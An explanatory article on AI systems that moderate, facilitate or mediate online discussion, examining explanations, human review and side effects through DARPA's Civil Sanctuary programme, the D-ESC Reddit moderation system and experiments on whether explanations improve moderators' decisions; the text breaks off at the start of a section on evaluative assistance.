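# Explanation, human review and attention to side effects as safeguards for AI that intervenes in online discussion

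## How AI intervenes in online discussion, and the three safeguards

Software now helps run much of online discussion. AI systems remove posts, suspend accounts, suggest milder wording and, in some research projects, write messages to calm arguments. Each of these actions is an *intervention*, and each can do harm. Designers and regulators try to limit that harm with three safeguards. The first is an *explanation*, the reason the system gives for its action. The second is *human review*, in which a person can approve, stop or reverse the action. The third is attention to *side effects*, which are consequences other than the intended one for the person addressed, the community or people outside it.

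The simplest tools apply fixed rules. AutoModerator, for example, uses them to filter content and catch spam on Reddit, a site made up of thousands of communities called subreddits. Classifiers, which learn from labelled examples to sort text into categories such as toxic or harmless, flag posts that a word list would miss. Large language models generate text, so they can also take part in the discussion. *Evaluation and Facilitation of Online Discussions in the LLM Era* (Korre, Tsirmpas and colleagues, 2025) lists uses for them including warning people about rule violations, suggesting rewordings, tracking who is speaking too much and summarising long threads.

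### Moderation, facilitation and mediation

A system can respond to the same quarrel in very different ways. In an invented example, people on a town's forum are discussing a plan to close the high street to cars. Dana, who runs a bakery there, writes that the plan will ruin her. Tom, whose daughter cycles to school along the street, replies that only an idiot puts bread before children. Dana calls him a fanatic. A dozen posts later, nobody is discussing the street any more. Ruth, who uses a wheelchair, asked early on where she would park and still has no answer.

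*Moderation* enforces the rules of a platform or community, mostly by removing content or restricting users. A moderating system would check the posts against a rule such as "no personal attacks", delete Tom's and probably Dana's, and perhaps suspend Tom for a day. *Facilitation* means taking part in a discussion to improve it. A facilitating system would summarise the arguments so far, steer the thread back to the street and point out that nobody has answered Ruth. *Mediation* is facilitation in a dispute. *A Framework for AI-Supported Mediation in Community-based Online Collaboration* (Cho, Zachry and McDonald, 2025) defines it as a process in which a neutral third party helps the disputants reach an agreement voluntarily, without imposing a decision. A mediating system would ask Dana and Tom what they each need, learn that Dana needs delivery vans before seven and Tom needs a clear street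 at half past eight, and propose closing hours that either is free to refuse.

Researchers do not always follow these definitions. Computer scientists tend to write "moderation" and social scientists "facilitation", and some use the two interchangeably. *Can Language Model Moderators Improve the Health of Online Discourse?* (Cho, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses "conversational moderation" for a moderator's conversation with an offending user, which is facilitation under the definitions above.

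Mediation requires the most knowledge. Cho, Zachry and McDonald propose that a mediator has to understand the content of the dispute, the culture of the group and the people in it. If Dana and Tom fell out over something else last year, they may not really be arguing about the street, and a mediator could not learn that from the thread.

### From deleting posts to answering them

Early automation mostly deleted posts and banned users. *Fostering Online Civil Sanctuaries with Theory-Informed Automated Content Moderation* (2023), a conference abstract about an AI moderator named HUGO, argues against this approach on the grounds that people whose comments are deleted have no chance to defend them, that filters miss incivility too mild to justify removal, and that forum operators who delete comments quietly are not accountable to anyone. Cho, Zachry and McDonald add that moderation systems tend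 to intervene only once a conflict is visible, sometimes after it has done harm, and that removing content or users rarely addresses the underlying disagreement.

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds research for the US Department of Defense. Its solicitation notice of 1 September 2021, DARPA's *Civil Sanctuary* (2021), invited proposals in human-computer interaction, dialogue generation and intelligent agents for AI moderators that would encourage "positive behavioral norms" inside users' own conversations. The programme's web page, DARPA's *Civil Sanctuary*, gives the purpose as humanitarian assistance and disaster response, where people need social media to exchange urgent information. DARPA wanted to expand moderation from "detection/deletion to proactive, cooperative engagement". The AI moderators would learn by watching human experts mediate online, then guide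 groups of users towards following the platform's guidelines. Commercial platforms might later obtain the technology through vendors. DARPA now lists the programme as complete.

The full announcement, quoted in The Sociable's *DARPA wants AI to moderate social media groups*, set two phases. Teams would first build a prototype in at least one language other than English, then extend it to two or more such languages and to changing guidelines. Ulicny, in *Creating 'Civil Sanctuaries' Online with NLP*, describes work in German and Hindi by the contractors Raytheon BBN and SIFT. The research institute SRI International and the University of Pittsburgh built the Great Facilitator, a system that explains to a user why a post breaks the guidelines and suggests another wording. The University of Pittsburgh's *Dr. Malihe Alikhani awarded $1 million DARPA grant* says Civil Sanctuary funded the work.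 The developers tried the system on their own subreddit. SRI's *Center for Vision Technologies is working to make social media more civil* reports preliminary evidence of more civil language but gives no figures, so the only support for the claim is the developer's own statement.

Neither the notice nor the web page mentions explanations, human approval or the side effects of the agents' own messages. The risks described on the web page come from users who break the rules. All three safeguards appear in *Principles for AI-Assisted Social Influence and Their Application to Social Mediation* (Perera, Memory and colleagues, 2024), by a research team with DARPA funding. The paper presents D-ESC, a system for Reddit moderators. In their ethics statement, the researchers write that they believe explainability, a human in the loop and awareness of side effects have mitigated some of the system's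 risks, though they do not claim to have measured by how much.

Critics objected to the sponsor more than to the method. Senator Rand Paul (2023), in *Ranking Member Paul Opening Remarks*, told the Senate's homeland security committee that the goal was to "exponentially multiply the government's ability to coordinate censorship of online speech". DARPA's texts do not support so strong a reading, since the aim they describe is upholding the platforms' guidelines, and Paul named no post that the programme had suppressed. The Sociable made a narrower point that is harder to dismiss, that a technology built to generalise could later serve censorship or disinformation, in English as easily as in Hindi. The three safeguards offer little protection against this, because a moderator who reads a clear reason and approves the action is still applying the norms the operator has chosen.

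### What can go wrong

A *false positive* is acceptable content, or an innocent account, that a system flags as breaking the rules. Even an accurate system can produce many of them when violations are rare. Suppose that 100 posts in 10,000 break the rules, and that a classifier catches 90 of these while wrongly flagging 2 per cent of the other 9,900. It flags 90 + 198 = 288 posts, and more than two thirds of those are acceptable. Perera and colleagues report that moderators often see false positives from toxicity detectors and so hesitate to adopt similar tools.

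Many of these errors come from misread context. Detectors can be overly sensitive to profanity, so they may flag friends who swear at each other affectionately. Language models do better with some kinds of context, but Korre and colleagues found that they still struggle with irony and humour. Systems that don't delete anything can also misread a discussion. When Cho, Zachry and McDonald interviewed 14 Wikipedia contributors about disputes on the site, the interviewees noted that AI summaries often left out elements specific to their community. A facilitator that posts such a summary gives participants a skewed account of their own argument.

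An intervention may also silence people whose anger is justified. Perera and colleagues concede that their system tends to treat outrage as harmful, although outrage is sometimes reasonable, and that users may feel an algorithm is watching or judging them. They also cite concerns about discrimination, because classifiers misjudge posts from some populations more often than posts from others.

Intervening can also make a quarrel worse. Korre and colleagues describe a trade-off in timing, where a facilitator who stays silent too long risks escalation, but one who steps in needlessly can increase toxicity. Even experienced human facilitators are not confident they can spot the right moment. A ban may simply move the quarrel, since the banned user can retreat to a community where everyone agrees with them.

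Covert influence became a more serious concern once systems began to write messages. HUGO's developers compared its replies with human ones on more than 170 linguistic features and found the two styles indistinguishable. This similarity may make the replies pleasant to read, but it also means Dana could change her mind about the street without knowing that a machine had persuaded her. Perera and colleagues cite research suggesting that people may be more easily influenced by an AI system than by a person.

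### How each safeguard should work, and what it assumes

An explanation should let a reader catch an error. Suppose Ruth writes, "Calling Dana an idiot does not answer my question", and a classifier recommends removing her post. If the recommendation includes the reason "contains the insult *idiot*", a moderator can see at once that Ruth was objecting to the insult. A toxicity score alone would not have shown this.

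That only works if the stated reason actually produced the recommendation and somebody reads it. *Explainability and Hate Speech* (2024) found that real moderators often ignored generic explanations. The reader must also be able to tell a good explanation from a bad one, which is difficult when the bad one sounds sensible. A reader who spots an error then needs the power to act on it. Ruth might understand why her post vanished and still have no way to get it back.

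Human review supplies that power, but it depends on the reviewer knowing something about the case that the system does not, having time to look, and forming her own judgment. *Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, undermines that judgment. If a moderator properly examines one in five of the 288 flagged posts and approves the rest on trust, about 158 of the 198 innocent posts still come down with her formal approval, even if she makes no mistakes in the cases she examines.

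Attention to side effects should catch harm that the system's target doesn't measure. If the target is fewer insults, the number on the high street thread falls when Tom stops insulting people, but it falls just as much when Tom, Dana and Ruth all leave the forum. Whoever checks for side effects has to think of counting departures and estimate roughly how many people would have left anyway. They must also be willing to change or switch off a system that is meeting its target.

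How successful an AI moderator appears can depend on who rates it. Cho, Liu and colleagues took 20 heated Reddit conversations and paid participants to play the offending user in a short exchange with an AI moderator. These players then rated whether the moderator had been fair and specific, and whether it had made them more cooperative and respectful. Other participants read the finished conversations and answered the same questions. For every moderator built on GPT-4, the readers gave significantly lower scores than the players on cooperation and respect, but similar scores on fairness and specificity. Because the players were acting a part, neither set of scores shows what real users would do.

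### Where a person can stand

A person can oversee the system at three points. She can approve an action before it takes effect, which engineers call having a *human in the loop*. She can monitor the system while it acts and halt it when something goes wrong. Or she can hear an *appeal*, a review after the fact requested by the person affected. Korre and colleagues use "human in the loop" in a broader sense when they recommend keeping one to prevent, detect and correct errors. These three tasks correspond roughly to the three points.

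Approval offers the most protection but takes the most time, because a person must approve every action before the AI takes it. The user's post can stay up in the meantime, unlike in pre-moderation, where a platform holds back the post itself until a moderator has checked it. Monitoring lets one person oversee many conversations, but people have often read a mistaken message by the time the supervisor reacts, so the supervisor can only prevent the next mistake. Large platforms rely heavily on appeals, which take up reviewers' time only when someone contests a decision. Appeals therefore miss cases where the user never noticed the removal or left without contesting it.

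The right position therefore depends on how far an error can be undone. A moderator can restore a deleted post, though the discussion may have moved on without it. Nobody can take back a tactless message from an AI mediator once Dana and Tom have both read it.

### Who reads an explanation, and where it comes from

A *moderator* needs enough evidence to accept or reject a recommendation quickly. The *affected user* needs to know which rule applied and what to change or contest. Generic published rules are a poor substitute because they allow many different interpretations, as *Fostering Online Civil Sanctuaries with Theory-Informed Automated Content Moderation* points out. An *auditor*, such as a regulator or outside researcher, needs records of many decisions, because each removal may come with a reasonable explanation even when the system removes one group's posts far more often than another's.

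The fourth audience is the *community*, which needs to know that an AI system is present and what it is trying to achieve. Korre and colleagues hold that users must be aware of the system and that platforms should ideally ask for their consent. Perera and colleagues are less sure that openness always helps, because disclosure can have side effects of its own. Telling people about attempts to influence them may make them wary of taking part even where nobody is trying to influence them. If disclosure would weaken some good that a system does, they also think it unclear whether disclosure leaves society better off. Still, a community that doesn't know about the system cannot object to it, which is a serious drawback even if secrecy makes the system more effective.

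Some explanations come from an *interpretable model*, which reaches its decisions by steps that a person can read. *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025) gives a table of personal-attack language in which each cluster of expressions has a score. The cluster for direct insults to someone's intelligence scores 0.84, and its sample terms include both "you are an idiot" and "trump is a racist". Anyone who reads the table can see that this cluster includes an opinion about a politician, and can object before the model judges any new posts.

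The alternative is a reason written after the decision. A classifier flags Ruth's post, and a language model then writes that Ruth was escalating the conflict. That explanation may be fluent and plausible even if the word "idiot" alone triggered the flag. A *faithful explanation* reports what actually produced the output. A moderator has to test for faithfulness, because she can't establish it by reading more carefully. She can, for instance, delete "idiot" from Ruth's post and run the classifier again. If the flag disappears although the supposed escalation is still there, the explanation was wrong.

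## How one system explains an intervention and asks for approval

D-ESC (Dialogue Assistant for Engaging in Social-Cybermediation) is a DARPA-funded system for Reddit moderators. It builds its explanations from the same rules that produce its recommendations, so a reader can follow an intervention from the post to the moderator's click and see where a mistake could enter. The system can also reword hostile posts and write its own messages, but Perera and colleagues describe most fully how it recommends removing a post.

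### Scoring the post

Off-the-shelf classifiers first rate every post for emotions such as anger, fear and sadness, for sentiment on a scale of one to five stars, and for toxicity, with separate ratings for insults, threats and obscenity. Another component looks for the author's stance on a topic. For example, it extracts a belief (regret) with a strength of 3.0, a sentiment of −1.0 and an attitude of −3.0 from the sentence "I really regret having an abortion".

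The researchers wanted features that a person can understand. A moderator can look at a post with a high score for anger and disagree with the score, but she cannot see how the classifier arrived at it, because the classifiers are neural networks. Only the steps of D-ESC that come after scoring are readable. If the town's forum were a subreddit, and the toxicity classifier gave Ruth's objection to the word "idiot" a score of 0.95 because it contained that word, every later step would use that score as given.

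Whether a post should be removed depends on the community, even when its score is high. A gaming community may enjoy witty insults that would be out of place in a support group for patients. D-ESC therefore learns from each community's record of removals. The researchers reconstructed these records with a method from *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit* (Chandrasekharan and Gilbert, 2019). A program stores every comment as it appears, then retrieves the same comment from Reddit a day later. If the word "removed" has replaced the text, a moderator or administrator took the comment down, and the stored copy still has the original wording.

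The method detects that a comment disappeared, but not why. Chandrasekharan and Gilbert also discarded more than a million replies to removed comments, because moderators had told them that such replies sometimes vanish automatically with the parent comment. Without that step, Ruth's harmless reply could enter the data as a violation whenever a moderator removed Tom's insult.

### Rules that can be partly broken

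D-ESC uses three types of rules. *Community* rules describe how often moderators in a subreddit intervene and by what means. *Indicator* rules connect a score to an intervention, for example "moderators of r/Argaming remove posts that express sadness". *History* rules take into account earlier unhealthy posts by the same author, as moderators had recommended in interviews. The system learns a weight for each rule from the removal record. A large weight on "moderators of r/Argaming do not remove posts" makes the system less likely to recommend removals there. In r/LabourUK, the learned weights link toxic posts with removal.

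These rules often conflict. To combine them, D-ESC uses *probabilistic soft logic*, a programming language that Bach, Broecheler and colleagues (2015) describe in *Hinge-Loss Markov Random Fields and Probabilistic Soft Logic*. In soft logic, a statement can have any truth value from 0 (false) to 1 (true), so "this post is toxic" can be true to degree 0.95.

A rule can then be partly broken. One example is the rule "if a post is toxic, a moderator removes it". If the toxicity of a post is 0.95 and the truth value of "a moderator removes it" is 0.60, the conclusion falls short of the condition by 0.35. Bach and colleagues call this shortfall the *distance to satisfaction*. If the truth value of the conclusion is 0.95 or higher, the shortfall is zero and the rule adds no penalty.

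The program has the toxicity score but not the moderator's decision, so it finds the removal value that breaks the rules least. It multiplies each rule's shortfall, or the square of the shortfall, by the rule's weight and adds up the results to get a total penalty. The value with the lowest penalty is the most probable under the model, because probability falls exponentially as the penalty rises. The penalty is a convex function, meaning it has no false low points where a search could get stuck, so a computer can solve very large problems of this kind.

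### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not come from D-ESC. Ruth's post has a toxicity of 0.95. The rule "moderators remove toxic posts" has a weight of 2, and the rule "moderators in this community rarely remove posts" has a weight of 0.5. Let x be the truth value of "a moderator removes this post". The toxicity rule falls short by 0.95 − x, and the community rule falls short by x. With squared penalties, the total is

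2(0.95 − x)² + 0.5x²

At x = 0 the total is about 1.81, because the toxicity rule is badly broken. At x = 0.95 it is about 0.45, all of it from the community rule. The lowest point lies where the slope is zero:

−4(0.95 − x) + x = 0, so 5x = 3.8 and x = 0.76

The penalty there is about 0.36. D-ESC would lean towards removal, though less strongly than the toxicity score alone would suggest.

For any pair of weights, the answer with squared penalties is 0.95 times the toxicity rule's share of the total weight. The table compares this answer with the one from unsquared penalties.

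| Weight on "moderators remove toxic posts" | Weight on "moderators in this community rarely remove posts" | x with squared penalties | x with plain penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.48 | anything from 0 to 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.19 | 0 |

With plain penalties, the heavier rule decides the result, which Bach and colleagues describe as "winner take all". Squaring the penalties produces a compromise, so a moderator can tell from the number that the rules disagreed. Perera and colleagues do not specify which version D-ESC uses. If it uses plain penalties, a moderator who sees a value of 0.95 cannot tell from it that the community's custom counts against removal.

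An x of 0.76 doesn't necessarily mean that moderators would remove 76 out of 100 such posts. Bach and colleagues allow these values to be read in several ways, including as degrees of belief or as rankings. Someone would have to compare the values with actual removals to find out how often moderators remove a post with a value of 0.76.

### From the rules to a sentence

To write an explanation, D-ESC collects the rules that recommend an intervention and drops any rule containing a statement with a truth value below 0.5. In the researchers' example, the statement that a post is toxic has a value of 0.95, but the statement that its author will remove it has a value of only 0.03, so D-ESC drops a rule that links the two. In the worked example, "this post is toxic" (0.95) and "a moderator removes this post" (0.76) both pass, so the toxicity rule stays. If the weight on the community rule rose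 above 1.8, the value of the removal statement would fall below 0.5 and D-ESC would drop the toxicity rule.

The system then sorts the remaining rules into those about the author's earlier posts, those about feelings and those about positive or negative sentiment. It fills in a ready-made sentence for each group. Perera and colleagues give this example: "Historical data suggests that posts expressing anger and sadness are frequently removed by moderators."

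*SPLAIN* (Kazakova, Hwang and colleagues, 2023) presents a similar technique for cyberattack warnings. Templates produce dull prose, but each D-ESC sentence can be traced to rules the system actually used, which makes it more faithful than a reason written after the decision.

The sentence can still mislead by omission. D-ESC collects only rules in favour of intervening, so the moderator never sees the rule "moderators in this community rarely remove posts", even though it lowered the value from 0.95 to 0.76.

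The filter, as the researchers describe it, also uses truth values but not weights. Suppose Ruth's post scores 0.9 for sadness, and a sadness rule has a weight of 0.1. Adding this rule to the worked example moves x only from 0.76 to about 0.765, yet the rule passes the filter, and the explanation could mention sadness alongside toxicity as if both had mattered.

SPLAIN addresses part of the problem by letting the reader expand a warning to see the words that triggered it. In one sample, a program for detecting outrage gave the tweet "This change is an attack on my wallet" a value of 70.15 per cent, with "attack" as the trigger. A reader who expands the warning that far can see that the tweet is a complaint about money. The D-ESC sample lists emotions but not the words that triggered them. Its dashboard offers further reasoning details, so a moderator could perhaps find the problem with "idiot"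 there, or by reading Ruth's post.

Even a fully expanded explanation would not reveal everything. Kazakova and colleagues concede that designers cannot always identify a direct causal link between a machine-learning model's input and output, and that some explanations can then describe only the general method. This applies to D-ESC's scores. A moderator can trace the recommendation to a toxicity score of 0.95, but she can't trace that score any further without testing the classifier herself.

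### What a habit of removal justifies

The sample sentence about anger and sadness describes what moderators often do. This helps a moderator, particularly a new one, who wants to treat a post as her colleagues would, but it does not show that the post breaks a rule. D-ESC could correctly report that moderators often remove toxic posts, and removing Ruth's post would still be a mistake.

Some of moderators' habits are also hard to defend. Chandrasekharan and Gilbert trained a separate classifier on the removals of each of 100 subreddits, then picked out the comments that at least 85 of the classifiers would remove. From these they identified eight widely enforced norms. Most are unsurprising, such as those against racist hate speech and personal attacks. But moderators also removed criticism of moderators, including complaints about removals and calls for more transparency. They removed support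 for Donald Trump in some subreddits and opposition to him in others. A system trained on such data could accurately explain that moderators often remove complaints about moderators, but that is a poor reason to remove a new complaint.

The summary "Frequently removed by moderators" may also hide disagreement among them. If one moderator removes every sarcastic post and another removes none, a summary of past removals may mostly reflect the decisions of the one who works longer hours. *Venire* (2024) presents a system that uses machine learning to select cases for a panel of moderators to review. Its designers wanted to make decisions more consistent and reveal hidden disagreements, and they tested it with moderators on real cases from the subreddit r/ChangeMyView.

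An explanation could name the broken rule instead. *Asking For It* (Samory, Pamfile and colleagues, 2025) introduces ModQ, which takes in a community's full set of rules and identifies the one that applies. If ModQ identified "no personal attacks" as the rule Ruth had broken, a moderator could check her post for someone she had attacked. A claim about what moderators usually do gives the moderator nothing comparable to look for. Naming a rule doesn't fully solve the problem because, as Samory and colleagues point out, communities enforce their rules inconsistently.

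Explanations that draw on an author's record can also be hard to interpret. Perera and colleagues give the sample "At detection time, 74 posts by the same author had been removed by Reddit." How damning that number is depends on whether the author wrote 100 posts or 20,000. The sentence also omits why Reddit removed the posts and whether any of the removals were mistakes.

Old mistakes can then influence new recommendations. With the weights of the worked example, a mild post with a toxicity of 0.2 has a removal value of 0.16, so D-ESC would not recommend removing it. If we add a history rule with a weight of 1, and the statement "this author has a pattern of unhealthy posts" has a truth value of 1, the removal value rises to 0.67. The filter drops the toxicity rule because 0.2 is below 0.5, so the explanation would mention only the author's past. If the moderator approves the removal, it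 is added to the author's record and makes the next recommendation more likely. If a classifier once misread a person's harmless slang, that mistake could make removal of their posts more likely for a long time.

There are still good reasons to consider an author's history. Perera and colleagues cite research on the comment sections of CNN, IGN and Breitbart, where users who were eventually banned had become more antisocial over time. Someone may also persistently provoke others without writing any single post that deserves removal. Designers could keep most of the benefit of considering history, while limiting the damage, by counting only removals that a person had reviewed and confirmed.

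### Approval with one click

The dashboard shows a moderator the recommended action and the explanation. She approves or rejects the action with a single click, and D-ESC carries it out only if she approves. She can also view information about the incident, the user and the subreddit, and send feedback that the developers intend to use to improve the models.

This arrangement includes human review, but the technology does not require it. The same predictions could automatically trigger messages about possible violations whenever the system was confident that a moderator would act. Perera and colleagues found that moderators typically preferred a dashboard or report that let them verify the system's judgment. *MoMoE* (2025), which presents a later moderation system, similarly calls for justifications that allow moderators to oversee the AI and step in.

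The researchers wanted to spare moderators mental effort while giving them enough evidence to "support and elicit the recommended action". This is an awkward goal for a safeguard, because a sentence that elicits approval works well when the recommendation is right, but Ruth needs one that makes the moderator hesitate. D-ESC collects only the rules in favour of intervening, which is much better suited to eliciting approval than to prompting hesitation.

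One-click approval also suits some moderators more than others. *Towards a Better Modqueue* (2024) reports a survey of 106 active Reddit moderators about the queue in which they review posts. Apart from accuracy, no objective dominated, and the moderators disagreed about which aids would be useful. A moderator clearing a long backlog may want a quick button, while one who wants to understand a quarrel before acting may need to read the whole thread.

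The feedback could be the most valuable part of the dashboard because it would supply information that the removal record lacks. When a post stays online, a moderator may have reviewed it and decided to keep it, or nobody may have looked. Samory (2021) studied this difference in *On Positive Moderation Decisions*, using public moderation logs from 49 subreddits. The comments that moderators explicitly approved often contained insults, swearing and heated argument. On many measures, including toxicity and anger, they were more similar to removed comments than to unreviewed ones.

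This matters for any system that learns from removals. Samory trained classifiers to separate removed comments from unreviewed ones, and their median accuracy was 74 per cent. Accuracy fell to 58 per cent when the task was to separate removed comments from approved ones. The classifiers correctly identified only 46 per cent of the approved comments, slightly worse than chance. They were simpler than D-ESC, so the figures don't apply directly to it, but D-ESC's removal record has the same gap.

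Each rejection on the dashboard would mark a post that a person had considered and kept, which is the kind of example the record lacks. Perera and colleagues report no results from a model retrained on moderators' decisions. Any benefit would depend on how carefully moderators review each post, since a thoughtless approval would be recorded in the training data as confirmation that the system was right.

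### How well the components predict

The researchers trained the rules on posts from November 2021 to June 2022 and tested them on interventions from June to October 2022. Testing on later posts is sensible because a system in real use also has to predict decisions that moderators have not yet made. The error was lowest when the model used all three types of rule together, which supports the idea that an author's history and a community's customs add useful information to the content of a post.

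The test measures agreement with moderators, which does not show whether the moderators were right. For example, a rule that correctly predicted the removal of complaints about moderators would improve the score. The researchers also call the measure "R2 error", for which lower values are better, but R² normally measures how well a model fits and rises as predictions improve. This makes the result hard to compare with those of other systems.

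A separate component tries to spot posts that will cause a quarrel before anyone is rude. Perera and colleagues observed that heated debates often begin when a conversation drifts off topic, as when somebody asks about vaccination in a subreddit for tips on working from home. They trained the detector without human labelling, using short runs of consecutive posts from one subreddit as normal examples. To create examples of deviations, they replaced the last post in a run with one from an unrelated subreddit.

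They then tried it on the abortion subreddit over two contentious days, aiming to detect the posts that moderators removed on the second day. The detector was 78 per cent accurate. For comparison, they report 74 per cent accuracy for earlier work that relied on hand-labelled data, and cite *Crossmod* (2019), which presents a system trained on Reddit moderators' past decisions.

The four-point difference is weak evidence that the new detector is better. Perera and colleagues do not state that both systems judged the same posts. The main accuracy figure in the summary of *Crossmod* is 86 per cent, from a test in which four moderators reviewed comments scored by the system. That study simulated live conversations from two subreddits with more than 10 million subscribers each, which are very different from posts made over two bad days in a forum about abortion.

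The 78 per cent figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of posts the moderators removed. If they removed 22 out of every 100, a program that never flagged anything would also be right 78 per cent of the time. The researchers report neither the number of posts nor the share removed.

The test could also make the detector look worse than it is. The moderators who evaluated Crossmod said they would have removed 95.3 per cent of the comments it flagged, yet 98.3 per cent of those comments were still online. Moderators evidently miss many comments they would remove, and D-ESC's test would count a correct flag on a missed post as an error.

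The rewording component uses a fairly small language model, with 770 million parameters, to rewrite highly toxic posts while keeping their meaning and style. Raters judged its versions more authentic than those of other methods, including one that used ChatGPT-3.5. This is encouraging for someone like Tom, who might accept a milder version of his post if it still sounded like him. But the raters judged only the text, so their ratings don't show whether he would accept it or whether Dana would reply more calmly.

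### What the researchers did not test

Nobody has evaluated D-ESC as a whole, and Perera and colleagues describe several difficulties in doing so. Clear cases of a community falling apart are mostly in subreddits that Reddit has quarantined or banned, where little activity remains. Large subreddits rely on AutoModerator and often see no need for mediation. Small ones devoted to respectful debate, such as r/AbortionDebate, are more willing to try it, but they provide few examples for training and worry about side effects and their members' privacy. Each subreddit also has its own guidelines and style of discussion, so success in one would be weak evidence that the system would work in another. The researchers' caution with data and interventions made a large trial even harder.

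These are good reasons for not having shown that D-ESC improves a community, but they do not explain the lack of evidence for the ethics statement's claim that the three safeguards mitigated some of the risks. The published tests cover the predictions and the rewordings, but not whether moderators understood the explanations or noticed when one supported a bad recommendation. The researchers also do not report how many recommendations moderators rejected, how long they spent on each, or how many mistakes they missed. Their work on side effects was mainly an unfinished simulation of how communities change.

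Some moderators who looked at D-ESC were concerned that an AI system might not fully understand the context of a conversation. Perera and colleagues could have examined that concern without waiting for a community to collapse. They could have given moderators old posts with a mix of correct and incorrect recommendations, shown explanations for only half of the recommendations, and counted how often the moderators approved a mistake.

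## Whether explanations improve people's decisions

D-ESC lacks a test in which researchers give people a mixture of correct and incorrect explanations and count the mistakes those people make. Three such experiments by other researchers, published between 2023 and 2026, studied paid online workers, professional moderators and ordinary users who wanted to report an illegal post.

### Spelling out what a post implies

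Some hostile posts contain no hostile words and rely on a stereotype that the reader has to supply. A moderator skimming for slurs will miss these posts, and may also remove a harmless post because it contains swearing. In *BIASX*, Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues (2023) tried to reduce both mistakes by explaining what each post implies. Their explanations name the targeted group and the stereotype if the post is toxic, or give the reason it only looks bad if it is harmless. For example, the explanation for a complaint about the rain that is full of swearing is "Uses profanity without prejudice or hate".

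The researchers recruited 454 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and asked each to judge the same 30 posts. Ten posts were easy to judge, ten were subtly toxic, and ten looked toxic but were harmless. To find the 20 harder posts, the researchers took posts that a toxicity classifier had misjudged and kept those whose correct label seemed clear to at least two of the researchers. They randomly assigned each worker to see no explanation, only the name of the targeted group, an explanation written by GPT-3.5 (an early OpenAI language model), or one written by the researchers.

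Expert explanations, which the researchers wrote themselves, raised workers' accuracy by 7.2 percentage points on the subtly toxic posts and by 7.7 points on the deceptively harmless ones. GPT-3.5's explanations added only 2.4 points on the subtly toxic posts, where many of them were wrong. The table shows how often explanations and workers were right when Zhang and colleagues reduced the workers' four possible labels to "toxic" and "non-toxic". All the expert explanations were correct.

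| Posts | GPT-3.5 explanations that were correct | Workers' accuracy with GPT-3.5 explanations | Workers' accuracy with expert explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtly toxic | 60.0% | 56.4% | 64.1% |
| Harmless but toxic-looking | 90.0% | 77.7% | 80.1% |
| Easy | 100.0% | 98.0% | 97.0% |
| All | 83.3% | 77.4% | 80.4% |

A bad explanation could make workers less accurate than no explanation at all. GPT-3.5 described one implicitly toxic post as harmless, and only 39.8 per cent of the workers who saw that explanation judged the post correctly, compared with 55.4 per cent of those who saw none. On another post, GPT-3.5 correctly identified a stereotype about transgender people, and accuracy rose by 20.5 points.

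However, the workers rejected some good explanations as well as accepting some bad ones. Even when every explanation was correct, they misjudged more than a third of the subtly toxic posts. A worker who had adopted GPT-3.5's verdict every time would have scored 83.3 per cent overall, better than the workers who combined its explanations with their own judgment.

The workers' opinions of the explanations also did not reflect the difference in quality. About 77 per cent of those given GPT-3.5's explanations agreed that the explanations had made them more aware of subtle stereotypes, compared with 78 per cent of those given expert ones. A platform relying on a satisfaction survey would have rated the two about equally.

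The figures come from only ten posts, so sixty per cent correct means that four explanations were wrong, and a different four might have misled more people or fewer. The researchers also decided which answers were correct, so the higher scores of more liberal participants could mean that they noticed more or that they shared the researchers' idea of toxicity. A current model would probably explain these posts better than GPT-3.5 did, but its wrong explanations could still mislead people.

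Explanations also raised the median time per post from 10.6 seconds to about 15, which would add more than an hour to a queue of 1,000 posts. Workers who saw only the name of the targeted group, a word or two, slowed down by about as much, so reading doesn't seem to account for the delay. More of these workers called the task mentally demanding (56 per cent, compared with 41 per cent of those who saw full explanations). The word "women" beside a post prompts people to look for sexism but gives no hint of where it might be. Zhang and colleagues, who wanted people to think harder, consider some extra time and effort justifiable, but they suggest that future systems might show explanations only for difficult posts.

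### What professionals do with an explanation

Professional moderators know their policy well, so they have less to learn from an explanation. *Explainability and Hate Speech* therefore tested mainly whether explanations made them faster. Twenty-five Snapchat moderators each judged 2,400 posts in three blocks of 800. In one block they saw only the post. In another they also saw a *generic* explanation, which named the rule the post had supposedly broken. In the remaining block they saw a *structured* explanation, with the relevant words highlighted and labelled. In "immigrants are parasites", for example, "immigrants" is labelled as the target and "are parasites" as a dehumanising comparison.

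The moderators took 18.14 seconds per post on average. Structured explanations saved 1.34 seconds, or 7.4 per cent, while generic ones made no measurable difference. For someone who reviews 1,000 posts, the saving is about 22 minutes out of five hours. Nine of the 25 moderators became significantly faster with structured explanations, thirteen did not change and three slowed down. The three who slowed down had all seen structured explanations in their first block, when they were probably still getting used to posts unlike those they normally review.

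In a survey afterwards, 60 per cent of the moderators said they used the structured explanations consistently, but only 8 per cent said so of the generic ones. This makes sense because a generic explanation repeats a rule they already know, while a structured one points to particular words in the post.

The faster decisions showed no significant change in accuracy on either kind of error that the researchers had planted in every block. A tenth of the posts broke no rule, and another tenth broke one but came with a wrong explanation whenever the block included explanations. For someone in Ruth's position, this is more reassuring than the results with online workers, because it concerns innocent posts and the people who actually decide about them.

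However, the moderators' explanations were unusually good because they came from human annotations. The researchers used these because the best available model for producing structured explanations had an F1 score of only about 53 per cent. (F1 combines the share of a model's answers that are correct with the share of correct answers that it finds.) They also made the planted errors less obvious, because they worried that moderators who noticed trivial mistakes would stop reading. The experiment therefore shows how much time a good explanation can save, but not how moderators would treat a system that was wrong half the time. Its measure of accuracy is also imperfect, because it counted a moderator as wrong if she disagreed with the crowdsourced label, even if she had applied the policy better than the crowd.

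### Arguments for more than one answer

Both experiments used *recommend-and-justify assistance*, in which the system proposes one answer and gives a reason for it. D-ESC also works this way. In *evaluative assistance*, the system gives arguments for and against several answers but recommends none, so the user has to compare them.

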